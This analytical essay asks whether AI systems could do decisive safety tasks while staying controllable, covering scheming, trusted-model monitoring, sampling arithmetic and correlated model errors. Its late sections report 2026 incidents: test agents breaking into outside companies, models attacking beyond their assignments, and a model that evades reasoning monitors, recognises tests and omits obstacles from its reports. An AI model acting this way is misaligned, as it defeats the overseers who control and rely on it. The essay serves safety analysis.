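# Which Proposed Decisive AI Tasks Could Be Done by AI Systems Humans Can Still Control

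## What makes a task decisive and an AI controllable

Several strategies for avoiding a catastrophe from advanced AI depend on AI systems to do much of the protective work. A catastrophe here means that people permanently lose control over powerful AI systems or suffer harm on a comparable scale. Four tasks recur in these strategies: finding and fixing vulnerabilities in the world's software, building systems that monitor the computing used for AI, doing alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), and advising governments. AI labour is attractive for all four because it is fast, easy to copy and increasingly skilled. But a system skilled enough for such work may also be skilled enough to do great damage, and developers cannot yet guarantee that it will have the aims they intended.

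A task is decisive if succeeding at it would greatly lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, whether all at once or cumulatively. An AI is controllable on that task if its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe even if the AI were working against its developers.

### Misalignment and scheming

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. It is scheming if it pursues a hidden aim covertly and strategically. A coding agent that openly ignores an instruction to finish its job is misaligned but not scheming. If it also conceals what it did, it comes closer to scheming. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) explains why the two tend to go together. Overseers who noticed an unwanted aim would try to remove it, so avoiding detection helps an AI pursue almost any such aim.

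It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched more than 183,000 transcripts that users had posted on X and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. None was catastrophic, and the count also includes misalignment without concealment. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability.

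Developers also cannot establish that a model is aligned by testing it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. It is therefore prudent to assume that any highly capable model might be misaligned. This does not rule out using such a model because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, alignment is sufficient but not necessary for control. A misaligned system may remain under control if the safety measures around it are strong enough.

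### One decisive act or many small improvements

Older thinking about decisive AI work centres on the pivotal act, a single action that by itself drastically improves the world's position on AI risk. In the usual example, one team builds a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and uses it to shut down every other AGI project by force. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Andrew Critch (2022) reports knowing a number of people who regard this, some of them half-jokingly, as the best or only way to reduce the risk. He thinks the intention alone does harm, because a laboratory known to be planning a pivotal act frightens its rivals, who then hurry to carry out their own first.

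Critch's follow-up essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), separates an outcome from the way people reach it. Suppose the world would be much safer with an "immune system" against rogue AI, including devices that can disable computers with electromagnetic pulses. If one institution imposed the whole system, that would be a pivotal act. Critch calls it a pivotal process if several states and companies reach the same outcome by separately designing, building and installing the devices in their own jurisdictions. He concedes that the coordination would be very hard.

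A reply to the essay accepts that a process is the right choice wherever it is more likely to succeed than an act, but objects to ruling out acts in advance. A project that refuses to attempt one is less likely to cause harm itself, but its refusal does not make harm from everyone else less likely. The reply's author expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones, and believes AGI would destroy the world within a few years of its invention. If so, slow coordination could be fatal. The dispute is therefore largely about how much time a distributed effort would have.

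The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up the distributed view in his essay *AI for AI safety* (March 2025). He shares the central idea behind pivotal acts, that people should obtain useful AI labour and use it to make the world safer. But he objects that the concept tends to carry the assumption that doom is the default, and that it misleads people about the kind of improvement they need. A very large number of actions by different people, institutions and AI systems can add up to safety even if none is dramatic alone. Carlsmith calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts" and credits the point to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that the term divides possible actions artificially and pushes people towards heroic ones, which is mostly not how anyone makes a complex system safe.

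The narrow term was useful, though, because it excluded things. If everything that helps a little counts as decisive, a modest research paper qualifies along with a worldwide ban. The sensible test is whether a task, taken as a whole, would change AI risk substantially. Fixing one flaw in one program would barely change it, but fixing most of the exploitable flaws in most important software might change it a great deal, because that would close a main route by which a rogue AI could acquire computers and money. None of the four tasks needs to be a pivotal act, but each has to pass this test.

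### Three security factors

To say what the small improvements must add up to, Carlsmith offers a deliberately simple model in the preceding essay of the same series, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. Each AI developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build and deploy safely. Safety consists in keeping the frontier inside the range. Three "security factors" govern whether that happens:

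- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. It extends the safety range.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development carries. It tells people where the frontier and the edge of the range are.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. It keeps the frontier from advancing too far.

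Carlsmith describes three ways to manage the risks of AI development. Safety progress removes dangers, risk evaluation identifies them, and capability restraint means holding off on development until it is safe to continue. One developer's caution achieves little if another's carelessness causes a disaster.

Alignment research serves safety progress, and Carlsmith considers it the most important use of AI labour. It also helps with risk evaluation, because learning how to make systems safe and learning how safe they are involve much of the same work. Patching software also serves safety progress as he defines it, which includes hardening the outside world. Secure systems make it harder for a rogue AI to copy itself out of its developer's servers or break into computers elsewhere. But he cautions that hardening can have strategic downsides. Some schemes for deterring reckless AI projects rely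 on rivals being able to sabotage one another by cyberattack, and better security everywhere would weaken those schemes.

Monitoring AI computing supports capability restraint. Carlsmith's list of technologies that AI might help develop includes on-chip monitoring mechanisms and inspection methods that reveal violations without exposing private information. Advising governments improves risk evaluation through forecasts and assessments, and it improves capability restraint through help with negotiation, the design of agreements, and policies such as export controls. But if the main obstacle to a pause in AI development is political will, as Carlsmith allows it may be, it is unclear how much even highly skilled AI labour on monitoring or advice would contribute on its own.

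### The controllable range

Carlsmith calls a zone of AI development the "sweet spot" if it meets two conditions. First, the most advanced AIs are capable enough to radically improve the security factors, provided that people can get them to use those capabilities. Second, given the countermeasures in place, any attempt by these AIs to disempower humanity would have at most a trivial chance of success, whatever their motives. Beyond the sweet spot, safety depends on the AIs choosing not to take over even though they could.

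The same idea applies to a single task. Let *c* stand for an AI's capability, *f* for the lowest capability at which an AI can do the task, and *k* for the highest capability at which existing safeguards would still prevent a catastrophe if the AI were misaligned. The controllable range for the task is then every level of capability for which

*f* ≤ *c* ≤ *k*.

The task sets the floor, *f*, and the safeguards set the ceiling, *k*. If the floor is above the ceiling, the range is empty, and any AI able to do the task is too capable to control. Some writers think this is true of every decisive task. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously and claims only that a range may exist, not that it would be wide.

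The floor and the ceiling can both change. Carlsmith suggests that helping with coordination might require less capability than alignment research, which would give the two tasks different floors. A commenter on his essay adds that people can make up for an AI adviser's weaknesses, so a human and an AI working together might reach the floor sooner than the AI alone. The ceiling rises when safeguards improve, and AI labour can help improve them. It also depends on the task, since a misaligned AI has more dangerous options in some jobs than in others, and it falls when people insist on a smaller chance of catastrophe.

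One objection to this picture is that capability is not one-dimensional. A critic who raised it in the comments on Carlsmith's essay accepts a single scale as a reasonable simplification for a toy model but doubts the notion of a safety range more. It could mean what a company could deploy safely if it did everything right, what it could deploy safely given the usual coordination failures inside a company, or what it will actually manage to deploy safely. These could differ greatly. The last is the one that matters, because safeguards work only if the company implements them.

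Carlsmith concedes that capability has many dimensions but replies that the model still applies, with the aim now being to stay out of unsafe regions rather than below a line. That seems right as far as it goes, but the change affects the four tasks. An AI that is superb at proving mathematical facts about programs but poor at long-range planning or at deceiving people could clear the floor for some security work while staying far from the ceiling. Advising governments is harder to do safely, because the ability to persuade officials is close to the job itself and is also one of the dangerous abilities. Having several dimensions also makes the ceiling harder to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that capabilities may interact in poorly understood ways, so even with agreed thresholds it would be hard to tell when a model had crossed one.

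The ceiling depends largely on a division of labour between two kinds of model. A trusted model is one that people judge very unlikely to be scheming, usually because it is weaker or older. An untrusted model is more capable and might be scheming, so people supervise it. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), in its survey of the field, describes an arrangement in which the untrusted model does the difficult work while the trusted model checks its output and refers suspicious cases to human reviewers. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) compare the capable model to an untrusted insider at a company, whose access the company restricts and whose activity it records. They expect supervision to become harder as the gap between the supervised AI and its overseer widens. A stronger monitor would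 narrow the gap, but it might itself be misaligned and fail to report what it detects.

### Three questions for each task

Whether a task has a usable controllable range depends on what capability it needs, what autonomy and access the AI must have, and whether anyone can check the output before it does harm.

Each task consists of several steps, and the hardest step that people cannot do themselves determines the minimum capability the AI needs. A general verdict that AI is "good enough for cybersecurity" or "good enough for research" is therefore of little use. For example, finding a flaw in a program and writing a safe repair for it are separate skills, and persuading thousands of organisations to install the repair may require no advanced AI at all.

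Autonomy is how much an AI does, and with what access, before a person reviews its work. Carlsmith's toy model counts access as part of "capability", but separating them is useful because people can limit an AI's access without making it less capable. Pistillo and colleagues divide what AI companies hand over to AI agents into three parts: carrying out the work, reviewing it, and making decisions such as which research to pursue or whether to deploy a model. A model that drafts a software repair for a human maintainer does only the first. If the same model can also approve the repair and install it on working power stations, it does all three and is far more dangerous. People can therefore control a more capable AI on a task that needs little autonomy, although each pause for human approval slows the work.

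Checking an AI's work means telling good output from bad, and doing so early enough. Both are easier for some kinds of work than for others. A computer can check a formal proof that a program meets its specification, and the check is equally good whoever wrote the proof. No comparable check exists for advice on how to respond to a foreign government, and officials may act on bad advice before events show that it was bad. The kind of check needed also depends on whether the harm would come from one severe action or build up over thousands of slightly flawed outputs.

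Human review does not scale easily to the volume of AI activity. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at leading AI companies review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity, and automated monitors cover most of the rest. Early evidence is mixed on whether AI assistance helps reviewers. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions relevant to overseeing AI. Without help, groups of three raters correctly answered about 36% of the questions that the AI had got wrong. The figure was about 21% with either of two kinds of AI assistance, even though one of the two raised the raters' overall accuracy. The raters were recruited from an online platform and were not specialists in the work they judged, and the comparison does not establish that the assistance caused the drop. It does suggest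 that reviewers who rely on an AI may come to share the AI mistakes they are there to catch.

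## Failure in a single act and failure spread over many

How much supervision can achieve depends on how the work might go wrong. In a concentrated failure, one or a few actions each do severe harm, as when an AI agent deletes the only copy of a hospital's records. In a diffuse failure, harm builds up over many outputs, none of them severe alone. For example, an AI that summarises evidence for a ministry might slant every summary slightly in the same direction. A supervisor who catches 95% of bad outputs would prevent most of the harm from the slanted summaries, but would not save the hospital's records if the deletion was among the 5% missed.

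Either failure can happen without any hidden aim. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They expect severe harm from such mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misalignment, since ordinary safety engineering works well when there is no adversary. A misaligned AI, however, could choose the moment when one bad action would do the most damage, so supervisors have to plan for that.

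### The xz backdoor

A well-documented human attack on software security came close to causing a concentrated failure. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the programmer Andres Freund (2024) reported that remote logins were using too much processing power on computers running Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the affected software and about 0.3 without it. Freund traced the cause to xz, a widely used file-compression package, into which someone had inserted a backdoor, a concealed way of getting into other people's machines.

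According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trusted Contributor Plants Sophisticated Backdoor in Critical Open-Source Library*, the backdoor was discovered just weeks before it would have entered the latest versions of Debian and Red Hat, the two biggest Linux distributions. Red Hat gave the flaw the maximum severity score, and the US cybersecurity agency urged users to return to an earlier version of xz. Few systems had the bad versions by then, and Freund noted that most of those were running pre-release software.

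Review before release had failed here. Most users escaped because new software takes time to spread and because one person was curious about a half-second delay. A supervision plan can't count on such curiosity, but it can include slow release. Shah and colleagues recommend staged deployment to guard against AI mistakes, along with verifying actions before they take effect and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes.

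### Replication failures in psychology

In psychology, the failure was spread over many papers that had each looked acceptable. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where they were available. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and the average effect in the replications was half as large. A later project covering more fields, reported in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tried to replicate 164 papers from 54 journals, including 58 psychology papers. Judged by statistical significance, 49.3% of the 164 papers replicated.

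A failed replication does not prove the original finding wrong, because the second study may differ from the first in an important way or may miss a real effect. The 2026 project applied thirteen definitions of success, and the replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, so about a quarter of the papers lacked support even under the most lenient definition.

Journals had accepted every one of these papers, and none did much damage on its own. Part of the problem was that journals prefer novel and significant results, so a literature can overstate effects even if each paper reports its findings honestly. When the 2026 project extracted every claim from a sample of 200 papers, about 90% of the claims were significant. A reviewer who reads one paper cannot see such a pattern. Researchers found it by rerunning the studies from a batch of papers.

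### What a random inspection can catch

People can usually check only part of an AI's work. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs. Reviewers check a random 500 and recognise 80% of the bad outputs they check. If exactly one output is bad, it has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the reviewers have a 4% chance of catching it (0.05 × 0.8) and a 96% chance of missing it.

Now suppose that 500 of the outputs are bad. The sample will contain about 25 of them, and the reviewers will recognise about 20. They still catch any particular bad output only 4% of the time, but the chance that they miss all 500 is roughly 0.96⁵⁰⁰, which is less than two in a billion. In general, if reviewers check a share *s* of the outputs and recognise a bad one with probability *r*, they catch at least one of *b* bad outputs with a probability of about

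1 − (1 − *sr*)ᵇ.

| Bad outputs among 10,000 | Outputs checked | Share of bad outputs that reviewers recognise | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 80% | 4% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 80% | 80% |
| 500 | 500 | 80% | almost 100% |
| 500 | 500 | 1% | about 22% |

The bottom row is the worrying one for diffuse failure. If reviewers recognise only 1% of bad outputs, they will usually find nothing and may conclude that the work is sound. Even if they found one bad output in a sample of 500, they would estimate about 20 in the whole batch, when the batch contains 500.

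A 5% sample is also much larger than the share of outputs that people at leading AI companies now review. At the rate Pistillo and colleagues report for these companies, people would check at most one of the 10,000 outputs, and that check would have a 4% chance of finding a problem even if 500 outputs were bad. Catching bad work therefore depends heavily on how well automated monitors recognise it.

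### Checking beforehand, or sampling and retraining

To guard against failure in a single act, people need to check every consequential action before it takes effect. This may not require checking every output. If an AI drafts thousands of messages but can move money only through one channel, the strict check belongs on that channel. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns AI in regulated companies, concludes that full review is worth the cost where checking is much cheaper than producing the work, as in copying data out of documents, but not where checking costs nearly as much as making the decision. A company might reasonably pay for full review even then to prevent a catastrophe, but reviewers who recognise 80% of bad actions will still let one in five through, even if they look at everything.

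Diffuse failure is easier to remedy, because people can sample the outputs, learn what is going wrong and retrain the model. Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) states that this is good enough in a low-stakes situation, meaning one where people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. Let *ρ* be the most damage any one decision can do, and let *k* be the number of decisions made before retraining can take account of it. The damage possible before retraining is then about *ρk*, and the situation is low-stakes if this is small compared with everything at stake. For example, if one output can do at most $100 of damage and 3,000 outputs go out before the retrained model takes over, the most damage they can do is $300,000.

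Christiano aims to keep the total loss over *T* decisions, relative to an aligned model, within some multiple of *ρk*√*T*. Since √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per decision shrinks as the model keeps learning. The mathematical guarantee holds for a simpler class of models than neural networks, though he expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

All of this assumes a training signal that separates good decisions from bad ones. A later commenter on the essay believes that developers have more or less solved the low-stakes problem. That may be right for work that people can judge, but where people recognise only 1% of bad outputs, retraining on their approval would reinforce the errors they miss. Christiano thinks that even in a low-stakes world, with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps, AI could cause enormous trouble if people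 did not understand those steps.

The replication project offers some evidence on how well human experts recognise bad work. It asked hundreds of them to predict which papers would hold up, and The New York Times (2026) reports that they were right about three-quarters of the time over 132 replications. Predictions by AI systems were not yet reliable enough to use on their own. Three-quarters is far better than 1%, but it would also produce many false alarms. Suppose reviewers judged good and bad outputs alike with 75% accuracy, and their sample of 500 contained 25 bad ones. They would flag about 19 bad outputs and 119 good ones, or 138 in total. If the sample contained no bad outputs, they would still flag about 125, and chance could easily account for the difference. Reviewers of this quality would need a much larger sample, or a second and more careful look at whatever they flagged.

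### Reversibility

Whether people can undo an action often matters more than how bad it looks at the time. If the hospital has a good backup, deleting its records is an inconvenience. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses "catastrophe" only for errors that cannot be repaired, and gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. It proposes an AI that recognises unfamiliar situations and asks a person for help, as an AI performing surgery might ask a human surgeon who is standing by.

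Relying on the AI to ask for approval suits an AI that makes honest mistakes. A misaligned AI might not ask, so people would have to decide in advance which actions need their approval, most obviously the irreversible ones. Some actions can be only partly reversed. A company can restore the previous version of a program within hours, but it cannot take back data that an intruder copied in the meantime.

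### Delay before harm shows

A delay between an action and the harm it does gives people time to intervene. The xz backdoor existed for weeks before it could reach most of the machines it threatened, and Freund found it in that interval. But a delay in noticing harm makes supervision less effective, because retraining cannot correct an error that nobody has identified. In practice, *k* therefore includes the time people take to learn that an output was bad, which Christiano acknowledges may be years for some decisions.

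The *New York Times* article mentions an extreme case from archaeology. In 1976 archaeologists discovered a hunting camp at Monte Verde in Chile, which they dated to about 14,500 years ago. Almost 50 years passed before an independent team repeated the work and dated the camp to between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago. The original researchers dispute the new dates. Checking old results takes time and money, and researchers get little credit for it. When the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell repeated an AI study and could not match its results, a journal rejected her paper for lack of novelty.

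Some fields correct their errors faster than others. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) observes that repeated testing has worked well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. Sampling and retraining are therefore a weaker defence for work whose results take years to show, even if the outputs are individually harmless.

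### Correlation between copies

The inspection example treated each bad output as a separate chance for reviewers to succeed. That is doubtful if copies of one model produced all the bad outputs, because the copies may share a single flaw. Suppose there is an 80% chance that reviewers can recognise this flaw. They will then see it either in all 25 of the bad outputs they sample or in none, so their chance of catching at least one is about 80%, compared with almost 100% in the calculation that assumed independence.

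Bringing in a different model as a checker helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasts from three models by different companies on 568 questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the average correlation between their errors at 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The cost of this is easy to work out. If *m* equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation *c* between each pair, averaging their forecasts leaves a fraction

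(1 + (*m* − 1)*c*) / *m*

of the variance of one forecaster's errors. For three people with a correlation of 0.2, the fraction is about 47%. For the three models it is about 85%, so consulting two more of them removes only 15% of the variance.

Majority voting has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions with a fixed set of answers. Models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same developer, and when they were more accurate. If that pattern continues, models will become less useful as independent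 checks on one another as their accuracy improves.

These studies measure errors on forecasts and test questions, so they do not establish that models would overlook the same acts of sabotage. They are still a reason not to count each additional AI reviewer as an independent chance of detection. The same caution applies to safeguards of different kinds. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques and notes that layering them would add no protection if they all failed under the same conditions.

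Correlation can also turn a diffuse failure into a concentrated one. If thousands of copies go wrong in response to the same event, many small errors arrive together, and people have no time to sample and retrain. But once reviewers confirm a shared flaw, they know what to look for in everything else the copies have produced.

### Where the four tasks fall

Vulnerability patching is more prone to concentrated failure than to diffuse failure. An important program may run on millions of machines, so a single flawed patch could expose all of them. People can reduce this risk by installing the patch in stages, which gives them time to notice trouble and withdraw it. Diffuse failure is also possible, since thousands of slightly careless repairs could leave the world's software harder to maintain. Checking a sample of the repairs is a reasonable way to detect this.

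The risk in compute monitoring is more concentrated in single failures. One hidden weakness could let a large AI project go undetected, and an ordinary software update can't correct an error built into the chip. The harm might also go unnoticed for a long time, because a monitoring system that someone has deceived can produce the same reassuring reports as one that works. However, a monitoring scheme might need only a handful of designs, so people could examine each one far more thoroughly than they could examine every patch.

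Failures in advice to governments would more often be spread over many briefings. A slant across hundreds of briefings could shift policy without any one of them looking wrong, and officials rarely learn what would have happened if they had acted differently. If several governments consulted the same few models, they might all err in the same direction, and a second opinion from another model would be a weak safeguard. But a single recommendation during a military crisis could also lead to an irreversible step, so it would need independent scrutiny before anyone acted on it, however reliable the earlier briefings had been.

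A single alignment research project can involve both kinds of failure. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, argue that AI research inside a company could plausibly count as low-stakes. In their design, one copy of the model answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. Another runs experiments in an offline data centre, which developers reset after a fixed period, such as 12 hours. Limited access and regular resets make it hard for either copy to do much harm with a few bad actions. The argument also assumes that the system is not extremely superhuman and that human judgement is fairly sound on the questions involved. It does not apply where a few bad actions could do serious harm.

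The research eventually informs a decision of that sort, whether to deploy the next model. Bowkis and colleagues describe how undetected errors in many studies could feed into one overall safety assessment, and a mistaken assessment could lead people to release a misaligned AI before anyone found the error. People can sample the studies and correct them over time, but they have to get the deployment decision right before they act on it, and they must base it on those same studies, including any whose errors the sampling missed.

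## How capable and how controllable AI systems are in late 2026

By late 2026, the best AI models can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person several days. That year, models from two leading companies also broke into other organisations' computers during the companies' own tests. The completed tasks help to estimate the lower limit of the controllable range, and the break-ins its upper limit.

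### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a human expert would need. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff estimate the length of each task, have the model attempt the tasks, and fit a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

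METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at just over three and a half hours. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR reported "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March. The 80% horizon of Mythos Preview was only about four hours, according to the METR chart reproduced in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by the writer Ramez Naam.

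METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was then using. Few of those tasks were long, and only five of the 31 that took eight hours or more had measured human times. METR relied on estimates for the rest. The strongest models also succeeded at nearly all the tasks, leaving too few failures to show their limits. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from most of a working day to more than a working week.

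METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. That figure is second-hand, and METR again had to estimate how long people would need for the longest tasks, so it is better read as "days, not hours" than as exactly 40 hours.

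### What the horizons mean for unattended work

A 50% horizon is useful only if someone or something can recognise the failures. The gap between the two horizons of Mythos Preview gives an idea of how long a task one could leave to it without checking. If *h* is the 50% horizon, a curve of the kind METR fits gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four, *b* is 1, and the curve gives these values:

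| Chance of success | Longest task, in skilled-human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | about 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 95% | about 50 minutes |
| 99% | about 10 minutes |

The last rows are extrapolations and could be far off. Since 16 hours was a lower bound, the true curve may also be flatter, in which case the model would be less reliable on short tasks than the table shows.

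Errors also accumulate over a long job. If a job consists of ten four-hour tasks, each depending on the one before, a model with an 80% chance of succeeding at each task will complete the whole job about 11% of the time. If a computer can test each result and the model may try each task up to three times, that chance rises to about 92%, provided the attempts fail independently. They often won't, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but automatic testing still helps a great deal.

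Low reliability limits an AI's usefulness for decisive tasks more than it limits the harm a misaligned AI could do. An attack that works only 5% of the time has over a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, unless an early failure alerts somebody. A model can therefore be dangerous before it is reliable enough for a decisive task, which narrows from both ends the range of capability in which a model can do the task and humans can still control it.

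### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

Naam argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI does in practice. Using data OpenAI and Google released about work inside their companies, he estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates for current models based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long.

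Part of the gap comes from how human time is defined. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. Even after allowing for this, a gap of three or four times remains. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than ordinary ones, because a computer must be able to score them. The picture is less discouraging at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Results depended heavily on the kind of work, with 79% success at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models.

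AI systems do even worse at work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on real tasks from its own office. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which lead Epoch's general index of capability.

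AI systems are therefore much closer to the minimum capability needed for work that a computer can check than for work that needs taste or context. A week-long time horizon on software tasks is no evidence that a model could advise a government well.

### Break-ins during testing

The most serious known failure of control in 2026 took place between 11 and 13 July, when a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

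METR investigated separately and published its findings in August. OpenAI had intended to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another and inside the test, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Supervision failed, and detection also seems to have been slow, since OpenAI did not discover its agents' part in the attack until a week after it ended.

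METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored. This is closer to overreach than to scheming, because they pursued an assigned goal far beyond the permitted limits, and METR's conclusion doesn't require a lasting hidden aim. It is only partly reassuring, because agents with a hidden aim would have had the same access and the same week to use it. Hundreds of agents exceeded the limits together, which also matters for the calculations about independent copies.

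OpenAI's own research infrastructure was also breached that month, on 19 July, again during tests of hacking skill. A post on the forum LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), links to OpenAI's brief report on the breach.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, and that malicious software released by one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. A barrier that should have separated the exercise from the outside world was missing, so the models did not have to defeat it. The incident is strong evidence that a planned safeguard may not actually be in place. It is only weak evidence of scheming, because the known facts fit models that carried out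 a hacking exercise against the wrong targets.

### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

In September the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. The model ran in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking requests, switched off. It completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

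The testers had removed some of the supervision to see what the model would do, so no supervision failed in this case. Going beyond the assignment is overreach, and a high rate of overreach is not by itself evidence of concealment or a long-term plan.

OpenAI had reached nearly the opposite result. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its authority. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while Astra did so in none.

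Several differences could explain the conflict. The Institute counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness, so a weaker model might have tried as often and failed more. The two tests also presented different temptations. Astra may have recognised OpenAI's test as a test, because it closely resembled a well-known event. A score of zero also means little without many trials, since zero in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The Institute's result deserves more weight in judging whether a model is safe with real access to networks, because one clear demonstration of dangerous behaviour is more informative than good behaviour in a test designed around a known failure.

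OpenAI found a similar problem in Astra's successor. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Supervision worked in this case, in that OpenAI noticed the overreach before release and acted on it. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

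### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Advanced models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and supervisors can read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's safety report on the November release. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model was better at evading this monitoring in some tests, showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. The two models behaved about equally well on most alignment tests, but Mowshowitz points out that equal scores may mean alignment has worsened if models are getting better at recognizing tests.

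He adds that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but he doubts that monitoring will stay useful for long.

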